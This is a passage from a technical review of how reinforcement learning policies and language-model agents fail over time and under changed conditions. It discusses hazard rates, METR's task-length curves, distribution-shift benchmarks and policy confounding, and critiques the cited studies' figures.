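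This selection effect may explain some of the early failures in the marshmallow game. Bogdanov and colleagues pooled eight families of language models under 64 combinations of conditions, and some of these models had a burst of failures at the start. Once the impatient models had dropped out, the patient ones made up a larger share of the surviving runs.

The reasons that the agents gave also differed between early and late failures. Among failures in the first six steps, 42.6% of the explanations mentioned impulse or craving, compared with 16.0% in the last six. Fatigue rose to 19.7%, and weighing costs against benefits became the most common explanation. Some of this shift may reflect which models were left rather than a change in the agents as they waited, because impulse was also the most common explanation from GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, two of the models that tended to fail early.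 The models wrote these explanations before they gave in, and the group does not treat them as evidence of the actual cause.

### The dispute over half-lives

A dispute over language-model agents centres on the same problem. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tests agents on tasks from software engineering, cybersecurity and related fields. It records how long each task takes a human and plots the agents' success rate against that time. In 2025, the best agent it tested succeeded half of the time on tasks that take a human about 59 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take about 15 minutes.

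Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard of failure for each minute a human would need for the task could explain these curves. Each agent would then have a half-life. If it succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, it should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The model also predicts that the task length for 80% success is $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or about 32%, of the length for 50% success. METR's figures gave about 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He suggested that long tasks consist of many parts, each of which the agent has to get right, and that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

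Humans did better on long tasks than they would have with a constant hazard. Their success rate was about 50% at 1.5 hours and still above 20% at 12 hours. With a constant hazard, it would have halved with every further 1.5 hours, to about 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord suspected that humans might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also pointed out that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard, and that mixing easy and hard tasks could produce it in the curves for AI agents.

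A later reanalysis of METR's data fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets the shape. The hazard is constant when $k = 1$, falls with time when $k$ is below 1, and rises when $k$ is above 1. The estimate of $k$ was below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and gave up his earlier hypothesis. He put $k$ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

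The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. But the Weibull's estimate of the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is only a twentieth of the log-logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that nobody really knows the task lengths for 99% success.

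In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that neither the log-logistic nor the Weibull curve can show how the hazard changes during a task. METR's curves compare tasks of different lengths and don't record when in a task an agent goes wrong. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve that declines gently enough could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards, as long as some are harder than others. More generally, if $\beta$ is the slope of the log-logistic curve, any Weibull shape $k$ of at least $\beta$ within the tasks could have produced it. A Weibull fit across tasks likewise gives only a lower limit on the shape within them. When the fitted value is 0.6, the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising.

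Running an agent more than once on each task provides the missing information. Suppose a task has a constant hazard $\lambda$, so that one run succeeds with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Two independent runs both succeed with probability $e^{-2\lambda t}$, which is the chance that one run would succeed on a task twice as long and equally hard per minute. This holds for every value of $\lambda$, so it also holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided that the mixture is the same at all lengths. If hazards are constant, the curve for two successes is therefore the single-run curve at doubled length. For a Weibull hazard, the general relation is

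$$S_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\, t)$$

where $S_2(t)$ is the probability that both runs succeed. With $k = 2$, a rising hazard, the second run has the same effect as making the task 1.4 times as long. With $k = 0.6$, a falling hazard, it has the same effect as making it about 3.2 times as long.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data from individual runs and found no model whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. In one comparison, Zhao paired only runs started in different batches, to reduce the risk that a shared fault made both fail. In the older of two data releases, the intervals from this comparison indicated a hazard that doesn't simply stay constant or fall for all five of the most capable models. In the newer release, the comparison was possible for five leading models, and three gave the same result. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks whose lengths came from timing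 people, none of the ten models gave this result.

The case against inferring a falling hazard from METR's curves seems strong because it rests on a short mathematical argument, not on noisy estimates. The evidence for a rising hazard is much weaker. It depends on the assumptions that runs of the same task are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer, and METR never tested the same task at several lengths. Long tasks may be harder than the time humans take on them suggests. Zhao stresses that failing to detect a falling hazard isn't evidence that hazards don't fall.

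The hazard could rise during an episode if errors lead to more errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites repeated runs of tool-using agents, with the model and task held fixed. After a tool call that departed from the standard sequence, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. The paper distinguishes the average hazard across all surviving runs from the hazard within a single run, which depends on what has already happened in that run. In its simplified model, long-run survival depends mainly on how often the agent notices its errors and recovers.

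Starting every robot episode from the same state doesn't rule out selection effects. If actions are random, one humanoid may stumble at step 30 while another doesn't. If those that stumble soon fall, the hazard among the rest can drop later on. But a simulator records the step of every fall and can repeat any start or later state as often as necessary, so a tester doesn't need to infer the hazard from a success curve.

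### When early failures are not the main problem

In *RTPO*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) conclude that most of their model's errors came in the middle or later stages of a run, and that catastrophic early failure was not the main problem. They trained a small language model to handle airline customers' requests by querying and changing a booking database over several turns. Earlier actions changed what the model found in later turns, so a wrong change could cause trouble later. Of 160 runs recorded during training, 6.88% failed in the first turn, 22.5% within two turns and 39.38% within five.

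Their figures support the first claim better than the second. The percentages are of all runs, and 40% of runs succeeded, so about two thirds of the unsuccessful runs had failed within five turns. And as runs lasted 5.39 turns on average, five turns was most of a typical run. The hazard did rise after the first turn, from 6.88% to at least 16.8% in the second. The second-turn hazard can't be calculated exactly from these figures because some runs may have ended successfully after one turn.

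The timing and type of failure also changed during training:

| Training step | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 15.6% | 37.5% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 40.6% |
| Ended normally but failed | 46.9% | 53.1% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Never reached a final result | 37.5% | 9.4% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Failed in the first turn | 3.1% | 6.3% | 9.4% | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| Failed within five turns | 25.0% | 40.6% | 40.6% | 31.3% | 59.4% |
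| Average turns in failed runs | 13.3 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

At training step 10, many runs hit a limit without reaching a result. By step 50 this no longer happened, and the model failed by finishing quickly with the wrong outcome. The share of unsuccessful runs that failed within five turns rose from about 30% at step 10 to 100% at step 50. Successful runs also became shorter, from 4.4 turns to 1.9, so part of the change came from the model finishing everything sooner. The pooled figure of 39.38% does not show this shift towards early failure. Li and colleagues suspect that success fell after step 40 because the model had trained too long on only 30 tasks with a reward for success alone.

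These runs are weak evidence about converged policies because they come from a policy that was still changing. Judging by the percentages, there also seem to have been only 32 runs at each training step, so the 9.4% that failed in the first turn at step 50 would be three runs.

In another language-model experiment, *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) examined where the first invalid step occurred when models reasoned about medical images and text, and found that training moved failures later.

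In the baseline models, 58.6% of failures began in the first 40% of the reasoning. Penalizing early invalid steps most heavily during training cut this to 13.4%, compared with 21.6% for two other training methods. The paper checks whether each step is valid but doesn't restart the model from that step, so an early invalid step may not have decided the outcome.

Li and colleagues also warn that failure in the first turns of their runs doesn't prove that a run had reached a hopeless state, because a limited number of continuations can't rule out that some future policy would recover. A few restarts can mislead even for a fixed policy. If the policy has a 10% chance of success from some state, there is a 43% chance that eight restarts from that state will all fail.

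## What changed conditions do to a fixed policy

The failure rates and hazards so far each applied to one set of conditions. When the conditions change and the policy's weights don't, the average return can fall by the same amount for very different reasons. Suppose a humanoid can earn up to 1 point for each of 1,000 steps, depending on its speed, and its policy's average return drops from 1,000 to 980. The policy may walk slightly more slowly and earn 980 in every episode. It may topple immediately in 2% of episodes and earn 1,000 in the rest. Or it may fall at step 950 in 40% of episodes and earn 1,000 in the rest. The failure rates in these cases are 0%, 2% and 40%.

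To tell these cases apart, a tester has to record failures as well as returns. Most published tests record only one of the two.

### Where conditions can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify changes by the part of the interaction that they alter. They write the probability of everything that happens in one step as a product of five factors:

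$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

Here $s$ is the state, $o$ the observation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward. Training and use can differ in any of the five factors:

| Factor | What changes | Example for the humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| $p(s)$, at the start of an episode | Starting states | It begins in a slight lean |
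| $p(o \mid s)$ | Observations | The height reading is 5 cm too high |
| $p(a \mid s, o)$ | Implementation of the policy | A small onboard chip rounds the network's outputs |
| $p(s' \mid s, a)$ | Dynamics | The floor is slippery |
| $p(r \mid s, a, s')$ | Reward | Forward speed earns fewer points |

The first factor applies only at the start of an episode. If a humanoid starts normally and then slides into an unfamiliar posture on a wet floor, the dynamics have changed but the starting states have not. The CORE-RL tests described later also change the dynamics, by altering mass and friction. Random noise added to an action after the policy has chosen it is another change in dynamics, because the same choice now leads to different next states. By the same reasoning, torques that arrive a step late are also a change in dynamics.

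A frozen policy normally doesn't use the reward to choose its actions, so changing the reward changes its score but not its trajectories, and the humanoid falls as often as before. The other four kinds of change can all affect the failure rate.

Two changes can also mask each other. In an example from the same paper, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but its camera image is mirrored. It still sees "left" in 70% of episodes, so its observations look normal until it moves and the image shifts the wrong way.

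The size of a change matters as well as its kind. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) varied the physical parameters of six simulated control tasks, using new values both inside and outside the range used in training. When trained on varied parameters, PPO and A2C, another common algorithm that learns from freshly collected data, performed fairly well inside the range but less well outside it. These two plain algorithms also generalized better overall than two methods designed to improve generalization.

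### A gridworld test with continued learning

Wibowo's group compared all five kinds of change in one simple game on a 30 × 30 grid. The agent has to reach a target among ten obstacles and sees only the cells around it. The group trained DQN, A2C and PPO for 250 episodes, changed one factor, and continued for another 150 episodes. They repeated each experiment five times.

The agents kept learning after the change, so the success rates below reflect both the immediate damage and the recovery. The first row is the average over the 50 episodes before the change, and the other rows are averages over the 150 episodes after it.

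| Change at episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 95.8% | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Rounded outputs | 86.7% | 82.0% | 80.7% |
| Obstacles that move at every step | 80.4% | 58.5% | 45.8% |
| Different reward values | 74.7% | 62.6% | 67.9% |
| Start on a different side of the grid | 55.3% | 72.4% | 59.3% |
| View shifted by one cell in each direction | 44.0% | 55.6% | 75.6% |

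The shifted view harmed DQN the most but had little effect on PPO. Moving obstacles harmed PPO the most, while DQN recovered from them almost completely. Some of PPO's figures are higher than before the change because it hadn't converged by episode 250 and was still improving. Both algorithms had lower success rates under every changed condition than in runs without a change.

Only the first episode after the change shows a policy that has not yet learned from the new conditions. The success rates are moving averages over 50 episodes, so one episode can lower them by at most two percentage points. DQN's average fell by exactly two points when the starting side changed, which means DQN failed that first episode in all five runs. When the reward changed, the average stayed the same at first, as one would expect of a policy that had not yet trained on the new reward. It declined later, as DQN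 learned from that reward.

However, five episodes are too few to estimate a failure rate. The experiment also reports success but not return, so it can't show whether the two changed together.

### Noise and altered images

The taxonomy paper also reanalyses published tests in which the policies really were frozen. One of them, from a benchmark called Robust Gymnasium, used a PPO policy that had learned HalfCheetah without noise:

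| Noise during testing (standard deviation) | Average return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,751 | |
| 0.10 added to actions | 3,790 | 34% |
| 0.15 added to actions | 3,072 | 47% |
| 0.10 added to observations | 901 | 84% |
| 0.15 added to observations | 616 | 89% |

Disturbances with the same standard deviation may not be equally severe for actions and observations, so the table doesn't prove that the policy is more vulnerable to disturbed observations. The table also gives only average returns. An average of 901, about a sixth of the original, could mean that every episode earned a sixth of its usual return, or that one in six earned its full return and the rest earned nothing.

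Another benchmark, RL-ViGen, instead reports success rates but no returns for its simulated robot hand tasks. The policies learned from camera images and were then tested with the scene's colours changed or the camera moved. SGQN and PIE-G, two methods for learning from images, succeeded in 89% and 86% of episodes in training. A large colour change reduced these rates to 32% for SGQN and 60% for PIE-G. SGQN did better after a large camera change, succeeding in 51% of episodes compared with 16% for PIE-G.

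A third method, VRL3, had the highest success rate in training, at about 90%, but it never succeeded after even a small change of colours. After a small camera change, it still succeeded 61% of the time. Wibowo and colleagues estimated the training figures from published learning curves, but an error of a few points would not explain a fall from 90% to zero.

### A change in the middle of an episode

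Most such tests change the conditions before an episode begins, but in use, a floor can become slippery while the humanoid is already walking. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changes during an episode on simulated robot arms that follow written instructions to move objects. They ran 14 released checkpoints, each on the same 8,000 pairs of episodes.

In one episode of each pair, nothing unusual happens. The other episode starts from the same state with the same instruction and random seed, and the simulator replays the same actions until the arm first comes close to a chosen object. Then one thing changes and stays changed. There are eight such events, with 1,000 pairs each:

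- the target object or its destination moves;
- the camera shifts, or noise and a blocked area corrupt the image;
- the lighting or the colours change;
- five irrelevant objects or an obstacle appear.

Success fell for every policy, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Among the episodes that a policy had completed without the event, between 20.8% and 56.1% failed with it. The lowest share belongs to MolmoAct2 and the highest to SmolVLA, whose pairs divide as follows:

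| Outcome of the pair | MolmoAct2 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded both times | 5,091 | 916 |
| Succeeded only without the event | 1,336 | 1,170 |
| Succeeded only with the event | 264 | 287 |
| Failed both times | 1,309 | 5,627 |

Running each episode both with and without an event separates new failures from those that also occur without it. MolmoAct2 failed 2,645 episodes with an event, but it also failed 1,309 of these, about half, without the event. For SmolVLA, the share was 83%. A tester who saw only the episodes with events might blame the events for all of the failures.

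Comparing the two overall success rates would correct for this on average, but it would still understate the damage. SmolVLA lost the fewest percentage points of any policy, 11.0, because it succeeded in only 26.1% of ordinary episodes, yet more than half of those successes became failures. New successes can also cancel new failures in the average. In a separate experiment with the shifted camera, the success rate of the HiMem-WAM policy barely changed, from 72.5% to 72.6%, even though 66 paired episodes went from success to failure and 67 from failure to success. Some of these episodes were probably so close to the line between success and failure that a small disturbance could change the outcome.

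The events also differ in how many episodes they cause to fail. A new obstacle lowered each policy's success rate by 1.8 to 8.3 percentage points, and a change of lighting lowered most policies' rates by less than 3. Moving the target lowered success rates by 23.9 to 52.5 points and was the worst event for 11 of the 14 policies. Corrupted images reduced the success rate of one policy, Fast-WAM, from 43.4% to 0.3%.

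An event that only makes the arm slower or clumsier doesn't change the success rate, since a slow success counts the same as a quick one. The benchmark doesn't report returns. If success earned 1 point and failure earned 0, the average return would equal the success rate.

Timing turned out to matter too. The group took three policies and compared a camera shift in mid-episode with the same shift before the first step:

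| Policy | No shift | Shift from the start | Shift in mid-episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

A late shift in view did less damage on average, presumably because the arm had already made progress. But in 84 cases across the three policies, the policy succeeded with the new view from the start and failed when the view changed midway, so testing only from the start would have missed these failures.

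Many robot policies choose several actions at once and carry them all out before taking a new observation. Zhang and colleagues recorded how many outdated actions six policies carried out after an event, and the averages ranged from 2.0 to 7.5. Changing how often four policies received new observations didn't remove the loss in performance in any of 18 settings.

The benchmark's percentages don't measure how often a converged reinforcement learning policy would fail. The paper's descriptions of the 14 checkpoints mention demonstrations, robot data, video, and general image and text data, but not reinforcement learning. The policies mostly learned to imitate recorded actions and had no reward to maximise. The benchmark is still good evidence that frozen robot policies can lose many successes after one change, and its pairing method would work for any policy in a simulator.

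A failure here means an unfinished task, which may be harmless. Automated checks confirmed that objects remained visible, supported and free of collisions after an event, but they didn't prove that the robot could still complete every task, so some of the new failures may have been unavoidable. On the other hand, the success rates include the roughly 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the policy, in which the arm never triggered the event or the policy received no new observation after it.

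### A controller facing unfamiliar traffic

*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests policies trained by reinforcement learning on controlling computing resources. An online service runs as several identical copies, and every 15 seconds the policy can add or remove up to two of them. Too few copies make the service slow, and too many waste money. A *service violation* occurs when responses take too long or more than 5% of requests fail.

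The benchmark trained six algorithms, with five seeds each, on traffic that drifts up and down at random. It then tested the frozen policies on this traffic and on five other patterns, including *bursty* traffic with irregular spikes and *flash* traffic that suddenly triples and then subsides. The comparison also included the standard rule in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running such services. This rule needs no training and sets the number of copies to keep each processor about 70% busy.

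| | PPO | SAC | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, training traffic | 12.6 | 1.9 | 10.8 |
| Violations, bursty | 13.7 | 8.1 | 30.0 |
| Violations, flash | 19.1 | 18.9 | 15.0 |
| Cost, training traffic | $0.0036 | $0.0041 | $0.0032 |
| Cost, bursty | $0.0031 | $0.0037 | $0.0025 |
| Cost, flash | $0.0030 | $0.0039 | $0.0021 |

PPO had no violations on three calmer traffic patterns (constant, periodic and steadily rising), and the paper describes its violations as rising to 13.7 on bursty traffic and 19.1 on flash traffic. Compared with the traffic it trained on, though, PPO had barely more violations on bursty traffic and about 50% more on flash traffic. Even the increase on flash traffic is small compared with the spread between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 12.8 on the training traffic and 17.8 on flash traffic.

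SAC had fewer violations than PPO on bursty traffic, but it lost more of its reliability relative to training. Its violations roughly quadrupled on bursty traffic and increased tenfold on flash traffic, where it ended up level with PPO. The paper concludes that SAC generalizes more robustly than PPO but uses more copies of the service. SAC did cost more throughout, but its advantage on bursty traffic came mainly from having far fewer violations in training.

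Among the controllers that kept violations in check, the rule was the cheapest on all six traffic patterns. On bursty traffic, PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule but cost 24% more. Zhang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning helps on both types of unpredictable traffic, bursty and flash, but their figures support this only for bursty traffic. On flash traffic, the rule had fewer violations than every learned policy and cost much less than PPO or SAC.

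The rule's results also show that reliability can fall because new conditions are harder, not only because they are unfamiliar. The rule's violations nearly tripled on bursts, even though it had never trained on any traffic and so couldn't have overfitted to one pattern. Measuring how much of a policy's lost reliability comes from unfamiliarity would also require a policy trained on the new traffic, which the benchmark doesn't have.

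Unlike the other studies, this one reports cost and violations separately for the same frozen policies. On flash traffic, SAC's cost fell by about 5% while its violations increased tenfold. An operator who tracked only cost would have thought that the policy was doing better. The reward combines cost with a heavy penalty for each violation, so the average return probably fell, but the paper doesn't report it under the new traffic. The result therefore doesn't show a failure rate rising while average return stays steady.

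The violation figures, like the counts of server attacks in cyber defence, are averages that a few bad episodes could dominate. The paper defines a violation as a step that breaks the service limits, but it reports an average of 989 violations for one algorithm in episodes of 240 steps. The counts must be on some other scale, so they are safer to use for comparisons than as absolute rates.

### When training in the test conditions does worse

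The traffic benchmark lacks a comparison with policies trained and tested under the same conditions. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, using small versions of the video games PacMan, Pong and Breakout. The name comes from an analogy with tennis, where a player might learn the basic strokes better indoors and still play well in the wind.

The group listed every state of each game and the probabilities of moving between states. They then added random noise to these probabilities, so that PacMan or a ghost could occasionally end up somewhere the normal rules wouldn't allow. One kind of agent trained in the noisy game and the other in the normal game, and both were tested in the noisy game. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the group averaged the results over 500 agents of each kind.

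In many of the 60 variations, the agent trained without noise got a higher average reward than the agent trained with it, though one would expect the reverse. This happened at both noise levels and with two learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, each with two ways of exploring. Changes that a player would recognise gave similar results. Agents trained against ghosts that moved at random did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. In Pong, where the changes affected how the opponent's paddle moved, the advantage was smaller.

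Both agents earned less reward as noise increased. Surprisingly, training in the noisy game would have reduced reward further. Perfect learning would not have this effect, because it would find the best possible policy for the noisy game. The effect must come from how these algorithms learn with limited experience, perhaps because noise makes the consequences of an action harder to learn.

The effect did not appear in some versions of PacMan, where the agent trained with noise did better, as expected. In these games, the two agents had usually tried different actions in different states during training. When their exploration was similar, the agent trained without noise usually did as well or better. The link between exploration and performance is modest, with reported correlations of 0.43 in PacMan and 0.26 in Pong, and by the paper's definitions these should be negative.

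Most of the experiments used tables that store a separate value for every state and action. The group tried DQN in a supplement but describes the extension to deep reinforcement learning as an open question. A robot with continuous movements can't visit every state, so there is no guarantee that its training would behave the same way. Even so, it is unsafe to assume that retraining PPO or SAC on bursty traffic would reduce their violations.

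Bono and colleagues compared average rewards and did not report how often the agents lost. In PacMan, the reward combines points for food, a small penalty for each step, a bonus for finishing and a penalty for being caught. The agent trained without noise could have the higher average because the ghosts caught it less often, or because it ate more food before they caught it.

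## Why reliability can fall while performance holds

Average return can stay almost level while failures multiply if most of a policy's mistakes lie in states that it rarely reached in training. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Training corrects a policy mainly in the states it visits, and most strongly in those it visits often.
2. A mistake in a rarely visited state therefore costs almost no average return and can survive in a converged policy.
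3. A change of conditions can make the policy visit some of these states much more often.
4. Episodes that avoid these states run as they did before.

Suppose a humanoid enters a certain deep lean in 0.01% of training episodes and falls in 90% of those. If it never falls otherwise, its failure rate is 0.009%. Now suppose that on a polished floor it enters the same lean in 3% of episodes. If it still falls in 90% of those, its failure rate is 2.7%, which is 300 times higher. The other 97% of episodes are unaffected.

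If a full episode earns 1,000 points and an episode with a fall earns half that on average, the mean return drops from just under 1,000 to 986.5, or by about 1.3%. Even if every fall happened on the first step and those episodes earned nothing, the drop would be only 2.7%.

Training does not correct the mistake because it is rare and correcting it would add little to the mean return. At the same rate, the humanoid would enter the lean in about six of the roughly 60,000 full-length episodes in a run of 60 million steps. Learning to recover every time would raise the mean return by 0.045 points, less than half the 0.1 points it would gain by walking slightly faster so that every episode earned 0.01% more.

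### What the multiple depends on

Let $v$ be the share of episodes that enter the weak region, $f$ the probability that such an episode fails, and $g$ the probability that any other episode fails. The failure rate is then

$$q = v f + (1 - v)\, g$$

In the example, $v$ rises by a factor of 300, and $q$ rises by the same factor only because $g$ is zero. A policy that already fails for other reasons has a smaller multiple:

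| Failure rate outside the region ($g$) | Before the change | After the change | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.009% | 2.7% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.109% | 2.8% | 26 |
| 1% | 1.009% | 3.67% | 3.6 |

The change adds about 2.7 failures per 100 episodes in every row. A large relative increase in the failure rate therefore partly reflects how reliable the policy was before the change.

The example also assumes that $f$ and $g$ stay fixed, but a slippery floor would probably raise both. If $g$ rose from zero to 5%, most of the new falls would be unrelated to the lean. To determine whether rare states explain a particular loss of reliability, a tester would need to measure all three quantities before and after the change.

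The mean return stays stable only while few episodes are affected and each failure loses little reward. If the humanoid entered the lean in half of all episodes, the mean return could fall by up to 45%. With a penalty of 10,000 points per fall, even the original rise to 3% would lower the mean by an additional 270 points.

### Mistakes just off the usual path

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) looked for such mistakes in agents that had learned to play the Atari game Amidar. The player moves around a grid, earns points the first time it covers each line segment, and dies if it touches one of five enemies. They trained DQN agents until their reward levelled off, after about 50 million actions. The game always starts in the same state and contains no randomness, so an agent that always takes its preferred action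 plays the same game every time.

To take agents off this path, the group let a human or a different agent play the first 100 to 900 steps, or made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions mid-game. They also built an editable copy of Amidar to create valid positions that no player can reach from the normal start. They removed or shifted enemies, added a line segment, filled in up to four segments in advance, or started the player somewhere else.

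In one example, filling a single segment before the start cut the agent's reward by about a factor of ten, even though less of the level remained to complete. With segments already filled or a new starting position, agents mostly stood still and often died without filling a single segment. They also consistently overestimated their future reward when off their usual path, whereas in normal play their estimates were slightly too high or too low.

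The altered games were still playable. Agents trained from the beginning with filled segments earned 77% of the normal reward, and agents trained with random starting positions earned 90%. The evidence is weaker for the version with missing enemies, where even the agent trained for it earned only 14%.

Witty's group also tested whether the agents' narrow experience was responsible. Agents that began each training episode with 50 random actions earned nearly twice as much after human openings and in all the edited versions. All the agents, including the weak ones, learned from a replay buffer that favoured surprising experiences over routine ones. Such a buffer can give rare experiences more weight, but only if the agent has had them.

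The experiment shows that a high-scoring agent can play very badly a short distance from its usual path. The group altered every test episode and the average reward collapsed, so the experiment doesn't show that average holding steady.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on simplified versions of their Atari games, which avoids the objection that the new conditions may simply be harder. The agents' performance dropped sharply across several algorithms and network designs, while humans had no such trouble. The researchers conclude that the agents consistently relied on shortcuts. Their results are also about performance, so they don't show how much of the loss came from a few disastrous games.

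### One humanoid taking over from another

The best evidence on falls comes from *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023), which tested what happens when one trained agent takes over from another mid-episode. The researchers trained 160 agents on four walking and hopping tasks, including Humanoid. They recorded 200 episodes from each agent, kept the 100 with the highest return, and sampled five states from each of those episodes. Another agent then had to continue from each state for a fixed number of steps without falling.

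The floor, the body and the reward stayed the same. The starting states were also recoverable, since the original agent had gone on to complete a good episode from them. The table compares how often agents failed when continuing from their own states and when taking over from other agents trained with the same algorithm:

| Task | SAC, own states | SAC, after takeover | PPO, own states | PPO, after takeover |
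|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.92% | 38.0% | 3.91% | 81.6% |
| Walker2d | 0.78% | 26.9% | 0.00% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.37% | 32.6% | 0.85% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.63% | 2.70% | 1.03% | 3.52% |

Lan and colleagues plotted the states of six humanoid agents on a two-dimensional map and found that different agents' states hardly overlapped, even when the agents had trained with the same algorithm. Each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a different posture. When one agent took over from another, it had to move from the other agent's posture to its own without falling. Failures usually came soon after the takeover, so they are early-episode failures caused by an unfamiliar starting state.

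Agents trained to resist disturbed observations did not cope much better. Agents trained with SA-PPO, a variant of PPO, failed in 77.0% of humanoid takeovers from other SA-PPO agents, compared with 0.12% when continuing from their own states. Training on small observation errors evidently prepares a policy poorly for a completely different posture.

When one SAC humanoid agent took over from another, almost all of the loss in return came from falls, which supports the claim that episodes without a failure run much as before. Agents that survived the takeover earned an average of 2,733 points over the next 500 steps, compared with 2,743 for the original agents from the same states. Agents that fell earned an average of 319.

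The mean return also fell, to 2,004, because every test episode began with a takeover. But suppose only 3% of episodes involved an event this disruptive, such as a shove that left the humanoid in an unfamiliar posture. With SAC's figures, the failure rate would rise from 0.92% to about 2.0%, and the mean return would fall by about 0.8%. This drop would be hard to notice, since SAC agents in ordinary tests earned 5,650 points with a spread of 238, or about 4%, between agents.

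In this calculation, which uses measured failure rates, the failure rate still rises far more than the mean return drops. However, failures only double, because these agents already fell in nearly 1% of cases. A 300-fold increase would require a policy that almost never fails under its training conditions.

SAC estimates future reward as part of its training, and these estimates partly reflected the danger. The average estimate was 590 in an agent's own states. In states taken from another SAC agent, it was 305 when the agent went on to survive and 103 when it went on to fall. The estimates for the last two groups overlapped considerably, so a low estimate did not reliably predict a fall, but they were still more informative than the constant overestimates in Amidar.

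Lan's group then changed which states the agents visited in training by starting some episodes from an agent's own earlier states. This cut the failure rate after SAC takeovers from 38.0% to 5.8% without reducing ordinary returns. Too little experience of unfamiliar postures therefore probably caused many of the original failures.

### Habits that make a signal redundant

A policy can become unreliable off its usual path because it lacks practice there or because it has lost an ability that it had earlier in training. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrated such a loss in a small T-shaped maze. At the start, an agent sees a green or purple signal. It then walks to the far end and chooses between a green and a purple goal. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the matching goal, and loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one and 0.1 points for every step. The signal disappears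 after the start, but the agent can remember it.

A trained agent moves up when the signal is green and down when it is purple, then follows that side of the maze to the matching goal. After the first move, the agent's location reveals what the signal was, so a policy that ignores the signal from then on still reaches the right goal every time, as long as nothing pushes the agent onto the other path.

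The group calls this *policy confounding*, because the policy itself creates the correlation between location and goal. If $\Phi(s)$ is the part of the state $s$ that the network uses, a policy $\pi$ confounds it when, for some state and action $a$,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or when the probabilities of what comes next differ in the same way. The left side is the reward when the agent reaches $\Phi(s)$ through its own behaviour. On the right, $\mathrm{do}$ means that something has placed the agent there, regardless of what happened earlier. An agent that reaches the green goal along its usual path always earns 1 point. An agent placed at the green goal earns 1 point or loses 1 point, depending on the signal. An agent that always follows its usual path never gets data on the second case.

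To test this, Suau and colleagues trained PPO agents in the normal maze and regularly tested them in a version where ice in the middle made them slide from one path to the other. At first, the agents' returns rose in both mazes. Once the agents had settled on their two usual paths, their returns fell in the icy maze but stayed high in the normal one, so the normal learning curve alone would not have shown the drop.

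DQN agents coped with the ice when their replay buffer held the last 100,000 experiences, because the buffer still included earlier, more varied behaviour. With only 10,000 experiences, they got worse in the icy maze over time. Keeping 10% of their actions random prevented this decline even with the small buffer. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also solved the problem in this maze.

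In another task, the agent collects a key at the start of a corridor and opens a door at the end. Random actions did not solve the problem there. In the test, the agent starts near the door without the key. In training, it presumably still has the key almost every time it gets that far, even with some random steps, so it can rely on its location instead of remembering whether it has the key. In a third task, which needed no memory, the agent learned to ignore the number that showed its row because its usual path never left the top row.

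These are small grid worlds, and Suau's group leaves open how much policy confounding occurs in realistic tasks. They regard the postures in Lan's experiment as an example, and a follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (2025), cites that experiment among five earlier studies that report evidence of the effect. That interpretation is plausible but unproven, because a humanoid would fall after a takeover whether it had learned to ignore an important input or used all its inputs but had never practised recovering from that posture.

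### Variety in training levels

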